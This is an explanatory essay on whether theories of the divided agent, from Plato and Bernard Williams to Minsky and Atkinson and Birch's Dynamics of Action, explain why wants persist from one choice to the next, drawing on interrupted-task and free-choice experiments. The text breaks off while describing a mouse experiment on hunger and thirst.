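# Can competing desires within an agent explain why wants persist from one choice to the next?

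## What it means for a want to persist after a choice

Theories of the divided agent describe one decision-maker, usually a person, as a collection of parts with their own aims that compete to control what the whole does. Plato proposed such a theory in the fourth century BC, and psychologists, economists and artificial intelligence researchers have since developed others. Many of these theories try to explain conflict at a single moment, such as how someone can want a drink and yet refuse it. That leaves open whether the losing want will still be there at the next choice, and whether the winning want will win again or the person will have come to rank the options differently.

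*Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a 2026 blog post, gives the example of Bob, a vegan whose family serves him chicken at Christmas dinner. Bob thinks of himself as someone who does not harm animals and as a good member of his family, which for him includes accepting what the others give him. For most of the year the two wants rarely conflict, because his veganism guides his shopping and the family want arises mainly when he goes home. At the table he cannot act on both. If he eats the chicken, he feels guilty about the animal and may later donate to an animal charity. If he refuses, he feels guilty towards his family and makes a special effort to show gratitude and goodwill. According to the post, he feels guilty even if he made the correct decision by some overall measure.

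A footnote to the post gives a different ending, in which Bob might tell himself that his relatives are "disappointing non-vegans anyway" and from then on care less about pleasing them. So a want that loses out in one choice may last or shrink. Bob is invented, so his case shows what needs explaining but isn't evidence for any particular explanation.

### Three things that go by the name of persistence

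"Persistence" can mean at least three things here, and a theory that explains one can easily seem to explain them all.

Survival of the losing want means that a want stays active after the agent chooses against it. Bob's guilt is a sign of this. Steadiness of pursuit means that the agent keeps acting on the same want over a series of choices, as Bob does if he turns down meat at every meal from January to November. Stability of the ranking means that the agent ranks the options the same way from one choice to the next.

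A losing want can survive a choice, a pursuit can stay steady, and a ranking can stay stable, each without the other two. Suppose Bob eats the chicken on Christmas Day, feels so bad about it that he refuses the leftovers on the 26th, and then feels so rude that he eats again on the 27th. The losing want survives each time, while his conduct and his ranking keep changing. Now suppose a woman wants to get fit. In spring she prefers running to swimming, so she runs. By summer she prefers swimming, so she swims and has no lingering wish to run. She has pursued fitness steadily, although her ranking changed and no losing want survived. Finally, suppose a man has for years ranked pears above plums and plums above apples. He buys pears when the market stall has them, and when it has none he buys plums and thinks no more about pears. His ranking stays the same, although what he pursues changes with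 what the stall has.

### Wants, preferences and utility functions

A want (or desire) is a state that inclines an agent towards one thing, whether or not the agent acts on it. A preference ranks one option above another. Bob can strongly want to share his family's meal and strongly want to spare the chicken before he has compared the two. The blog post calls both wants and rankings "preferences", which is common usage but hides the difference between wanting two things and having decided which comes first. A sub-agent is a part of an agent that a theorist models as having its own aims. If Bob has such parts, "the vegan in Bob" would be one.

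The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the standard definitions, which start from the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. An agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) if both hold. Preferences are complete if at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds for every pair of options. They are transitive if A ≽ C holds whenever A ≽ B and B ≽ C do.

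Suppose Bob has three options: a nut roast at the family table, the chicken at the family table, or staying at home. He strictly prefers the nut roast to the chicken and the chicken to staying at home. Completeness requires him to prefer one option or be indifferent in each of the three pairs, and transitivity requires him to prefer the nut roast to staying at home. A utility function assigns each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. Bob's options could be assigned 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters for a ranking.

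If Bob had not ranked the chicken against staying at home, his preferences would be incomplete. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent Bob has compared the two and ranked them equally. The encyclopedia's example of preferences that may never become complete is a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

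Transitivity can fail too. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She brings A to a shop, where the dealer gives her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 10 cents each time. She now has her original stamp and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Philosophers dispute how much this "money pump" proves, since it assumes that her comparisons between stamps carry over to combinations of stamps and money. The example is still useful for understanding persistence, because her preferences never change and yet she cannot settle on a stamp.

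A single utility function can also produce something that looks much like a losing want. Suppose Bob's utility is √*a* + √*f*, minus the cost of anything he pays for, where *a* is how well he has treated animals lately and *f* is how well he has treated his family. Refusing the chicken leaves him with *a* = 9 and *f* = 4, for a utility of 5. Eating it leaves him with *a* = 4 and *f* = 16, for a utility of 6, so he eats it. A donation to the animal charity would add 5 to *a* and cost him 0.9. After eating, the donation raises √*a* from 2 to 3, a gain of 1, so he donates. If he had refused the chicken, the same donation would have raised √*a* from 3 to only about 3.74, a gain of 0.74, so he would not have donated.

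The numbers are made up, but they show that an agent with one fixed utility function and no parts can make amends to the side it chose against. This happens entirely because of diminishing returns. Each further unit of good to the animals adds less utility than the one before, so the agent can gain utility most easily by attending to a concern it has neglected. The arithmetic doesn't account for the feeling of guilt, but amends by themselves are weak evidence that Bob contains a vegan sub-agent.

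### Williams on desires that come back

The British philosopher Bernard Williams compares desires with beliefs to explain why a want can outlast a decision against it. He makes the comparison in "Ethical Consistency", an essay first published in 1965 and included in *Problems of the Self*.

Conflicts of both kinds, he observes, usually come from the facts and not from logic. A man may believe that a certain person became a Minister in October 1964 and also that this person is a Conservative. Each belief could be true until he learns that no such Minister is a Conservative. Likewise a thirsty, lazy man in a comfortable chair has a problem only because his drinks are elsewhere. Put one within arm's reach and both his desires get what they were after. (A nut roast would do the same for Bob.)

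Conflicting desires stop resembling conflicting beliefs once the person notices the conflict. To believe something is to believe that it is true, so someone who discovers that two of his beliefs cannot both be true has already begun to give one up. But a person can want something without believing he will get it, so discovering that two desires cannot both be satisfied does not in itself tend to weaken either.

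A second difference between beliefs and desires is that a rejected desire can come back after the decision. Someone who decides that a belief is untrue stops holding it, apart from odd cases in which he says he cannot help believing it anyway. A rejected desire may return as a general desire for something of the same sort, a desire for another particular thing of that sort, or, if the chance has gone for good and there is no substitute, regret. People also regret lost beliefs, but Williams argues that such regret always needs a desire to explain it. A father who has to accept that his son went down with the ship is sorry because he wanted his son to be alive, not merely because he used to believe that he was. When a desire is frustrated, the fact that the person had it is enough to explain the regret.

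Williams writes that a rejected desire can, "if not survive the point of decision, at least reappear" afterwards. This is weaker than saying that the want survives, and the difference matters when building a model. If Bob's want stays active all through dinner, something must keep it active. If it stops and a similar want appears the next morning, something else must have lasted in the meantime, perhaps a memory of the meal or a standing concern for animals that lay dormant until a reminder reactivated it. The blog post leans towards dormancy, comparing preferences to the human need for a steady body temperature, which takes up attention only when a person gets too hot or too cold.

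Williams first limits the comparison to desires without a moral side, and Bob's veganism is presumably moral. But Williams then argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in the same respects. Someone who had to neglect one claim to meet another may try to "make it up" to the people involved, even while convinced that he acted for the best. Williams answers the complaint that such regret is irrational by saying that decent people are disposed to feel it, and that an admirable moral agent cannot be very different from a decent person. His extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who killed his daughter for the sake of his expedition. Agamemnon might lie awake "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", even if he accepted every argument in favour of what he did.

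The argument so far is about what beliefs and desires are. It helps us understand why a losing want returns, and it gives a reason not to treat every such return as a mistake. It does not let us predict how often a want will come back, how strongly, or for how long. It also does not require a divided agent, because Williams's thirsty man is one person with two desires.

### From conflict to parts: Plato and Minsky

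Plato argued from conflicting desires to separate parts of a person. In the fourth book of *The Republic*, Socrates asks whether the soul has three elements matching the three classes of his ideal city. His premise is that the same thing cannot act in contrary ways at the same time, in the same part of itself and in relation to the same object, so anything that seems to do so must be more than one thing. A man who stands still and waves his arms fits this premise, because one part of him rests while another moves. So does a spinning top, because its axis stays still while its circumference turns.

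Socrates then turns to thirst, which in itself draws a person towards drink. Yet thirsty people often refuse to drink, so whatever holds them back must be something other than the thirst, just as an archer pushes the bow with one hand and pulls with the other. He calls the part that holds back reason and the part that thirsts appetite. He uses the story of Leontius to argue for a third part, spirit. Leontius noticed the bodies of executed men outside the city wall. He longed to look but covered his eyes, then gave in and ran up to the corpses, cursing his eyes. His anger opposed his appetite, so the two must be distinct. Young children are full of this anger before they can reason, so spirit must be distinct from reason as well.

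Socrates treats his premise as an assumption and promises to withdraw everything that follows from it if it proves false. Even if it is true, not every conflict divides a person into parts. Williams points out in a footnote that Plato does not infer a new part from every conflict, and that appetite can conflict with itself when only the facts prevent a person from having both things. On that reading, Bob may well be undivided, since a different main course would have ended his trouble.

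The larger gap, for the question of persistence, is that the premise concerns what happens "at the same time". It implies that parts coexist during a choice, but nothing about the day after. Leontius's anger does outlast its defeat, at least long enough for him to shout at his eyes, but that detail of the story does not follow from the argument.

The artificial-intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky (1986) gives a far more detailed version of the divided agent in *The Society of Mind*. He proposes that a mind consists of very many small processes, which he calls agents, each of them mindless on its own. In his running example of a child with building blocks, an agent called Builder stacks the blocks and another called Wrecker knocks towers down. Both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals inside a larger agency, Play. Play in turn competes with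 Eat and Sleep.

Suppose Wrecker is ready to smash the tower and Builder is still trying to make it taller. Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors. If the subordinates don't settle it soon, other agents take control. The conflict between Builder and Wrecker weakens Play-with-Blocks, and the child may turn to the dolls instead. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play as a whole, and the child goes off to eat or falls asleep.

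The principle of noncompromise describes how control changes hands. Minsky treats separately what happens to the agents that lose it. An agency that has lost control, he writes, can keep working internally and may be ready to seize a later opportunity. For example, a child can go to bed and still build towers in its head. His theory therefore has room for the losing want to survive, but the principle of noncompromise does not produce that survival, since it would work equally well if the losers simply switched off. Minsky also assumes, without explaining why, that Eat and Sleep grow stronger the longer they wait.

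In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analyzed decision-making structures mathematically and concluded that, under natural physiological limits, even the best possible brain can consist of parts in conflict. This removes one reason for dismissing Minsky's picture, the doubt that evolution would build a mind whose parts obstruct one another. The result does not address whether a losing want persists after the choice.

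Minsky explains steadiness over years in a different way. Large projects, such as learning a trade or raising a child, inevitably conflict with a person's other interests, and someone who could drop a plan at any moment would get very little done. Tricks of self-control help for a while. For example, Minsky describes fighting off sleep while working on a hard problem by imagining that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. For the most ambitious plans, he suspects that people learn to rely on agencies that change slowly, and that those shaping character and ideals are among the slowest. In his account, one function of the Self is to keep a person from changing too rapidly. When a passing inclination conflicts with a long-term ideal, the person feels guilt or shame and can reduce it by changing either what he does or how he feels. Both endings of Bob's Christmas fit this account,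 since he can send the donation or decide that his family matters less.

Long plans require slow-changing parts, so a person who carries out long plans presumably has some. This is plausible, but it does not explain what makes the parts slow to change. Minsky comes closest to an explanation in discussing the bonds between parents and children. He guesses that these bonds use a kind of memory that forms quickly and then resists change. His reasons are that animals that raise unrelated young are usually at an evolutionary disadvantage, and that a human infant needs constant models on which to base its personality. It would be a further guess that a career or a moral conviction draws on the same kind of memory.

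### What carries over, and where the explanation stops

For any theory that claims to explain persistence, we can ask what carries over from one choice to the next, and whether the theory derives that carry-over from something else or assumes it.

The answer can be mixed, as in Minsky's account of goals. He borrows a design that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first studied in the late 1950s, which he calls a difference-engine. It contains a description of a desired situation and sub-agents that respond to differences between that description and the actual situation. Each sub-agent acts in a way that tends to shrink the difference that triggered it. If the desired situation is a tower of blocks and someone knocks the tower down, the difference grows and the engine goes back to stacking.

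Minsky does not apply the design to wants that have lost a contest, but it extends to them easily. Suppose Bob carries a description of himself as someone who harms no animals. Eating the chicken widens the gap between that description and the facts, so whatever process works to close the gap has more to do after dinner than before. The losing want stays active and leads to a donation, and neither has to be stipulated. However, the description has to last through dinner, and the design assumes that it does without explaining why. Bob's square-root utility function also gives only a partial explanation, since his amends follow from his record so far but the function itself is fixed by stipulation. Minsky also counts persistence as one ingredient of having a goal, so "goals persist" is partly true by definition in his system.

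If Bob keeps caring about animals because a vegan sub-agent inside him does, the sub-agent's concern needs explaining as much as Bob's did, and adding another sub-agent inside the first only repeats the problem. Minsky uses a similar regress against the idea of a single central Self that watches the world on an inner screen, since that Self would need its own screen and another Self to watch it. He accepts that his own theory has to meet the same standard, because explaining the mind by parts that have thoughts and feelings would be circular.

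He replies that the parts can be simpler than the whole. Builder carries out fixed steps until the job is done, with no understanding of why children enjoy towers. Explaining the whole through parts like these leaves less to explain at each step down, and the chain of explanation eventually ends.

But the parts have to be simpler in the respect being explained. Builder is simpler than a child in almost every way, yet if a theorist assumes that Builder's urge never fades, the child's lasting interest in towers is no better explained than before. Conversely, two parts with constant aims but fluctuating strengths can make up a person whose ranking flips from one day to the next. The theory then derives the person's instability from parts whose aims it assumed to be constant.

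Minsky warns against picturing his small agents as members of a human community. He says they know too little to negotiate with one another, although larger agencies might be able to. A theory whose parts bargain, plan ahead or keep promises therefore gives each part many of a person's abilities from the start, and it still needs an explanation of why those parts keep their aims.

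## The Dynamics of Action, in which unmet wants build up

In *The Dynamics of Action* (1970), the psychologists John Atkinson and David Birch built a divided agent from much simpler parts than Minsky's. Each part is a tendency to do one particular thing, such as eat or study, and its state at any moment is a single number, its strength. Tendencies strengthen and weaken by fixed rules, without bargaining or planning, and the person acts on the strongest one. A tendency is a want in the sense used so far, because it can be strong while the person is busy with something else.

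Atkinson's better-known theory, from 1957, is about why people choose easy or difficult tasks, and it treats each choice as a separate episode. The 1970 theory takes time into account. According to Revelle (2008, *Cues, Tendencies and Actions*), it treats starting an activity and persisting at one as the same problem, since the time a person takes to start eating is also the time he persists at not eating.

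### Wants with inertia

Atkinson and Birch assume that a want lasts until the person satisfies it and does not grow unless something prompts it. Revelle compares this to Newton's first law, under which a body stays at rest or keeps moving until a force acts on it.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who proposed in 1926 that forming an intention creates an inner tension, or "quasi-need", which makes certain objects and situations attractive and lasts until the person carries the intention out. Lewin inspired Bluma Zeigarnik and Maria Ovsiankina to run experiments on interrupted tasks in the late 1920s (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025, *Interruption, recall and resumption*). In 1964 Atkinson and Dorwin Cartwright brought inertia into the psychology of decisions. They held that a tendency changes only when some force acts on it, as summarised in *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics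 of Task Difficulty Choices* (Slade and Rush, 1991).

Let T be the strength of a want and F the force with which the person's surroundings prompt it. Let c stand for how satisfying the act is. The theory then has one equation for a want that the person is not acting on and another for a want that he is acting on:

- not acting on it: dT/dt = F
- acting on it: dT/dt = F − cT

An unmet want therefore grows by F per unit of time. A want that the person acts on moves towards F/c, the level at which prompting and satisfaction balance. Suppose F is 3, c is 0.5 and the want starts at 10. If the person acts on it without a break, its strength falls to 8, 7, 6.5 and so on towards 6. It never reaches zero while the prompts continue. In Revelle's example, c is smaller for peanuts than for chocolate cake, so with equal prompting a want for peanuts levels off higher.

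The equation for an unmet want has no term for fading. If the prompts stop, F is 0 and T stays where it was, however long that lasts. Atkinson and Birch therefore assume that the losing want survives. They could have written dT/dt = F − kT, with a small fading rate k. An unmet want would then level off at F/k and fade once the prompts stopped.

*The Dynamics of Action* derives that a want that at first loses to another is eventually acted on. The want the person keeps acting on levels off in strength, while the unmet one keeps growing as long as something prompts it, until it is the stronger of the two.

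Atkinson and Birch give resistance a different equation. Some circumstances put a person off an act, such as the embarrassment of failing at it. These produce an inhibitory force I, which builds up a tendency not to act, N. Resisting takes effort even while the person isn't performing the act, so N drains all the time, at a rate r:

- dN/dt = I − rN

N therefore levels off at I/r whether or not the act occurs. The act's strength in the competition is the difference, T − N. Since T can grow without limit and N cannot, resistance delays an act without preventing it. If I is 6 and r is 0.5, resistance never exceeds 12, and a want that grows by 3 per unit of time needs at most four extra units of time to overcome it. Slade and Rush conclude that no inhibitory force, however strong, can permanently suppress an activity that something keeps prompting.

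*Approach Motivation*, a set of teaching slides from the Personality Project, gives the example of a classroom with an authoritarian teacher. The teacher's presence lowers T − N for talking and fooling about but not T itself, so a large "bottled up" tendency comes out when the teacher leaves. Revelle applies the same reasoning to test anxiety, which should hurt performance at the start of a test, when worry holds the person back from getting to work, but not later.

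This is hard to accept as a general claim. It implies that someone who gave up alcohol thirty years ago and walks past a bar every day must eventually drink, unless bars no longer prompt him at all. The theory allows for that exception, because F can fall to zero, but does not explain how it would happen.

### Chatter

Under Atkinson and Birch's rule, a person acts on their strongest want. Suppose a person has two wants, A and B. A has an F of 3 and starts at a strength of 10, while B has an F of 2 and starts at a strength of 8. For both, c is 0.5.

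| Step | Strength of A | Strength of B | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | A |
| 1 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | A |
| 3 | 8.5 | 9 | B |
| 4 | 11.5 | 6.5 | A |

At step 0 the agent acts on A, whose strength falls by 5 and rises by 3, while B's rises by 2. B is now stronger, so the agent switches to B. The losing want grows at every step, and the agent switches at every step shown. At step 5 the strengths of A and B are 8.75 and 8.5, so the agent acts on A twice in a row for the first time. Revelle calls the fault of switching so often "chatter". The agent behaves like a person who takes one bite of dinner, reads one line of a book and goes back for another bite.

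Smaller time steps make the switching faster. In the limit, the two strengths become equal and change together, and the agent divides its time between the two acts. Let T be the shared strength and p be A's share of the time. Then A is steady when 3 = 0.5pT and B is steady when 2 = 0.5(1 − p)T, which gives T = 10 and p = 0.6. Both wants settle at 10, whereas A would settle at 6 and B at 4 if the agent could attend to that want alone. So the theory explains how an agent divides its time between two wants over the long run, but it does not produce the sustained pursuit people show when they sit down and eat a meal.

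To stop the chatter, Atkinson and Birch added lags. In Revelle's example, eating a pizza does not immediately reduce the need to eat pizza. If acting on a want reduces it only from the second step onwards, the agent above goes from (10, 8) to (13, 10), (9.5, 12), (12.5, 14) and (15.5, 9), spending two steps on A and then two on B. But the theorist's choice of lag largely determines how long the agent persists with each action. A commitment to finish what one has started would also stop the chatter, through a quite different mechanism.

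### Revelle's repair

William Revelle, a personality psychologist at Northwestern University, reworked the theory in 1986 so that it needed neither lags nor a rule for picking the strongest want. In his version actions have strengths of their own. Cues in the surroundings (C) feed tendencies (T), tendencies feed actions (A), and actions drain the tendencies behind them:

- dT/dt = sC − cA
- dA/dt = eT − iA

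Here s is how strongly the cue stimulates the want, and e is how strongly the want drives the action. As before, c is how far the action satisfies the want, and i is the rate at which the action damps itself.

The resting values follow from setting both rates of change to zero. The first equation then gives A = sC/c. The second gives T = iA/e, and putting in the value of A makes this T = isC/(ec). (The values that Revelle prints are T = sCi/c and A = eC/c. These leave out some of the factors, and they agree with the derivation only if s and e are both 1.)

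With s and e at 1, two sets of values from Revelle's simulations show that a stronger want can accompany a weaker action. A cue of 3 with c at 0.06 and i at 0.05 gives a want of 2.5 and an action of 50. A cue of 1 with c at 0.03 and i at 0.1 gives a want of about 3.3 and an action of about 33.

When a person can't perform two actions together, Revelle lets each inhibit the other. The equation for action B gains a term −jA, where A is the strength of the rival action. While B is not happening, its own strength is zero, so B can start only when eT for B exceeds jA. If e and j are both 1 and the rival action has a strength of 20, the want for B has to exceed 20 before B can start. Once B starts, it weakens the rival action, which then inhibits B less. The agent therefore tends to switch completely from one action to the other, and so acts in bouts.

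One of Revelle's simulations has three incompatible activities under constant cues. The activity with a cue of 2 lasts longer once started than the activity with a cue of 4, because doing it barely reduces the want for it. The parameter c, which sets the size of this reduction, is 0.01 for the first activity and 0.04 for the second. In a simulation with six activities, the wants never settle at a steady level, and each action that starts leaves the other five wants growing.

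This improves on the lags, because the length of a bout now depends on how strong the wants are and how satisfying the acts are. Revelle still assumes the mutual inhibition. Like Atkinson and Birch, he also assumes that the losing want survives, because when an action is at zero, dT/dt = sC, which again has no term for fading.

Neither version produces a stable ranking if wants are ranked by strength, because the order keeps reversing. The rates stay constant, however, and Revelle takes personality to consist in them, as the characteristic speed at which a person's moods and desires change. On this view, a man who has alternated between feasting and dieting for twenty years may have had the same personality throughout.

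These equations can also describe wants that belong to different people. Revelle uses them to simulate four people in conversation, each with a want to talk that grows while someone else is speaking. The simulation produces turns of unequal length, but it does not reproduce Antill's (1974) finding that, as groups get larger, extraverts take up a larger share of the talking and introverts a smaller one.

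### What people do with interrupted tasks

Zeigarnik's 1927 experiment is the best-known evidence that unmet wants stay active. She gave 18 to 22 tasks to each of 32 participants, both children and adults, interrupted about half of the tasks, and then asked which ones they remembered. Of the tasks they recalled, 61 per cent had been interrupted. Zeigarnik herself reported an average ratio of 1.9 interrupted tasks for each completed one. In 1928, Ovsiankina gave 28 participants 8 to 12 tasks each and watched whether they went back to the interrupted ones unprompted when they had the chance. The resumption rate was 91 per cent.

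Ghibellini and Meier combined the later studies of both effects, from 59 publications, and found no memory advantage for interrupted tasks. Across 38 publications, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, with or without Zeigarnik's own data.

Part of Zeigarnik's original result came from how she calculated it. Suppose one person recalls 8 interrupted and 4 completed tasks, and another recalls 4 interrupted and 8 completed. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average to 1.25 and suggest an advantage for interrupted tasks, even though together they recall 12 of each. Zeigarnik's data still show an advantage, with a ratio of 1.61, when one averages the numbers of tasks before dividing. Ghibellini and Meier suggest that her participants may have cared more about the tasks because professors had more authority then, which is plausible but difficult to test now.

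In 1953, Atkinson found that memory for interrupted tasks depends on the person and the setting. Among his 83 students, those with a strong drive to achieve recalled 1.24 interrupted tasks for every completed one in a competitive setting. Those with a weak drive had their highest ratio, 1.27, in a relaxed setting. However, Ghibellini and Meier found that this drive made little difference on its own across seven studies that measured it.

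Resumption held up better than recall. Across 21 publications, people returned to interrupted tasks 67 per cent of the time. Resumption also matters more to the Dynamics of Action, because the theory is about what people do and makes no direct claim about memory. One small study suggests that resumption may not need conscious memory. Malerstein (1969) interrupted patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe form of amnesia, during a puzzle and left them alone for 20 minutes. Some went back to the puzzle although they could not recall it, but they may have done so out of boredom.

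Ghibellini and Meier describe 67 per cent as well above a chance rate of 50 per cent, but there is no reason to think that a person without a lingering want would go back exactly half the time. They acknowledge that a baseline is hard to calculate, because some experimenters left people alone with the materials while others gave them new tasks and measured how hard they resisted. The individual rates range from 36 to 100 per cent. A better comparison would be how often people return to tasks they have finished. That rate is not zero, since Reeve and colleagues (1986) found that people also kept showing interest in puzzles they had already completed.

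Some of the studies also give reason to doubt that a want lasts until the person satisfies it. McGraw and Fiala (1982) told some of 40 students that they would be paid for taking part, then interrupted all 40 during a jigsaw puzzle. The students who expected payment were noticeably less likely to resume. McGraw and Fiala think that being paid had replaced finishing the puzzle as the goal. If so, the want to finish ended without being satisfied, which the equations do not allow. In other experiments, people were less inclined to return to a task the more it resembled what they had done in the meantime. That fits the equations if the substitute task counts as partly satisfying the same want.

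The equations also do not distinguish between finished and unfinished tasks. A want falls gradually towards F/c for as long as the person works, and completing the task has no additional effect. To predict that people will return to a half-done puzzle but leave a finished one alone, a theorist has to add the assumption that success satisfies the want in a way that working does not.

### Repeated failure

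Revelle and Michaels added this assumption in 1976 to reconcile two theories of effort. In Atkinson's 1957 theory, people try hardest at moderately difficult tasks, because success at an easy task brings little pride and success at a very hard one is unlikely. Edwin Locke (1968) argued instead that people try harder as the goal gets harder.

Revelle (2019) sets out the argument in *Approach Motivation*. If a person's drive to succeed exceeds his fear of failure by one unit and his chance of success is p, his effort on the first trial is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5. If he succeeds, his motivation on the second trial starts again at its first-trial level. If he fails, the unused motivation carries over and he has twice as much. His expected effort on the second trial is therefore p(1 − p)(2 − p). When p is 0.2, expected effort rises from 0.16 on the first trial to 0.288 on the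 second.

If the carry-over continues, expected effort on trial n is (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). The peak moves towards harder tasks, from p = 0.5 on the first trial to about 0.42 on the second and about 0.21 on the tenth. After many trials the formula approaches 1 − p, so effort increases linearly with difficulty, as Locke said. Revelle points out that most of Locke's tasks involved many trials.

Revelle and Michaels used the derivation to account for results that were already known, and it assumes the carry-over from which everything else follows. An earlier experiment by Feather (1961) suggests that failure does not always have this effect. He had people fail repeatedly at a task and watched who kept at it. Among those with a strong drive to achieve, 6 of 8 persisted when he had described the task as fairly easy, but only 2 of 9 when he had described it as very hard. Atkinson's older theory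 can explain this without inertia, since failing at a task believed to be easy makes it seem moderately difficult and so more attractive, while failing at one believed to be very hard makes it seem hopeless.

Slade and Rush tested predictions that Kuhl and Blankenship had drawn from a computer simulation of the full theory. They analysed data from 126 students who watched eight dials on a simulated aircraft instrument panel and had to react quickly to abnormal readings. The students chose a difficulty level from 1 to 5 every four trials, for 13 choices in all. The simulation implied that students who were keener to succeed than afraid to fail would begin with harder tasks than the others, but both groups began at an average of 2.73.

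The simulation also implied that everyone would move to harder tasks and that the keener students would move faster. Both groups moved up at first, and Slade and Rush report that the keener students shifted faster. But the groups' averages hardly differed over the first four choices, reaching 3.67 in one and 3.63 in the other. The gap opened later, when the more fearful students drifted back to 3.22 and the keener ones stayed at about 3.6. If resistance only delays an act, as the theory holds, it is not obvious why fear would have its largest effect at the end.

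### Liking a rejected option less

The evidence so far concerns whether people go back to something they left. Other experiments test whether people's opinion of an option changes after they reject it, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion.

Jack Brehm ran the first free-choice experiment in 1956. In the usual version, participants rate or rank a set of goods, choose between two that they valued about equally, and then rate the whole set again. Ratings tend to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this combined change "spreading", and most explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. In this account, a person who has chosen one poster finds it uncomfortable to dwell on the merits of the other, so he comes to like it less.

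Chen and Risen (2010) objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that spreading would appear even if nobody changed their mind. Rankings measure preferences imperfectly, so a choice provides further information about what the person preferred all along.

Suppose 100 people each rank one poster 7th and another 9th, a gap of two places. In fact, 75 prefer the first by four places and 25 prefer the second by four. The average true gap is two places in favour of the first, so the rankings are right on average. Each person then chooses the poster they really prefer and ranks the set again, this time accurately. For the 75, the chosen poster goes from two places ahead to four ahead, a spread of 2. For the 25, it goes from two places behind to four ahead, a spread of 6. The average spread is 3, although no preference has changed.

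Many experimenters left out people like the 25 and compared the rest with a group that made no choice. This does not help, because the comparison group still includes such people. Chen and Risen found the same kind of mistake in a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). Children who had chosen sticker A over sticker B then chose B over a third sticker, C, only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected 50 per cent if the children's preferences had not changed. But if the children had slight preferences from the start, one would expect about 33 per cent, because B ranks above C in only one of the three possible orders in which A is above B.

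Chen and Risen then tested their objection. Eighty students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first placed 7th and 9th. Half made the choice between the two rankings and half made it after both. When the choice came in between, the average spread was 2.20 places. When it came afterwards, and so could not have affected the rankings, the spread was still 1.75, and the difference between the groups was not significant. In a second study, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 when the choice came in between and 0.94 when it came afterwards, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance.

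Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem Chen and Risen offered to support their objection is false as stated, although a version of it holds under narrower conditions. The experiments don't depend on the theorem. They are consistent with a real effect of choosing, but one much smaller than the raw spreading suggests.

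Researchers later redesigned the experiment to remove the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences modestly. The change may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* reports an experiment in which people rated holiday destinations higher after choosing them, both immediately and three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than following a computer's instructions.

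### Whether a want can grow while its object loses value

These results conflict less than they appear to with the Dynamics of Action, which predicts that a rejected option becomes more tempting with every prompt. One reason is that spreading adds the rise of the chosen item to the fall of the rejected one, so an average effect of 0.40 could come mostly from people liking what they chose more. In a ranking, the two movements are also not independent, because a print that moves up pushes others down.

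The situations also differ in what they leave unmet. If someone choosing between two posters wanted something nice for his wall, the poster he gets satisfies that want, and little is left to build up. An experimenter who stops someone halfway through a puzzle leaves the want to finish it unmet. The test for the theory would be a choice between things that satisfy different wants, such as food and sleep.

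A lower opinion of the rejected thing need not remove the want for it. Suppose rejecting B makes the agent value it less, so that the prompts for B have less force. In the example with A and B, halving that force from 2 to 1 would raise B's strength from 8 to 9 after the first step, instead of to 10. The want for B would still have grown, and it would now be stronger than the want for A, which would have fallen to 8.

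If every rejection halves the force again, B may persist without ever being acted on. Suppose B's strength starts at 8 and grows by 2, then by 1, then by 0.5 and so on. It never passes 12, so a rival that levels off above 12 will keep control for good. This would explain why some wants keep winning, which Atkinson and Birch's own equations cannot explain while the prompts stay constant. But it requires the loss of value to build up with each rejection, and experiments with a single choice do not show whether it does.

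On this account, if Bob refuses the chicken at Christmas and decides that it looked dry anyway, his wish to please his family can keep growing, because the chicken was only one way of pleasing them. If he decides instead that his relatives are not worth pleasing, he weakens the prompts for that want. The free-choice experiments measure something like his opinion of the chicken, while the interrupted-task experiments measure something like whether he rings his mother the next day. To find out how the two are related, an experimenter would have to follow the same people after the same refusal and measure both.

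## Hungry and thirsty mice, and learning programs with several drives

Hunger and thirst are easier to study in a laboratory than a man's wish to please his relatives, because researchers can produce both in a mouse by withholding food and water, and can record from its brain while it chooses between them. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* to study a puzzle that goes back to Aristotle, who asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey and popularised the puzzle as "Buridan's ass".

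### Eating and drinking in bouts

Richman and colleagues held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts that were equally easy to reach. One delivered water and the other liquid food, salted enough that eating would do little to relieve thirst. At irregular intervals the mouse smelled one of two odours, which signalled either that a reward was available or that licking would earn nothing. When a reward was available, the mouse got a drop of food or water, depending on which spout it licked first. A session lasted hundreds of trials and ended when the mouse was neither hungry nor thirsty.

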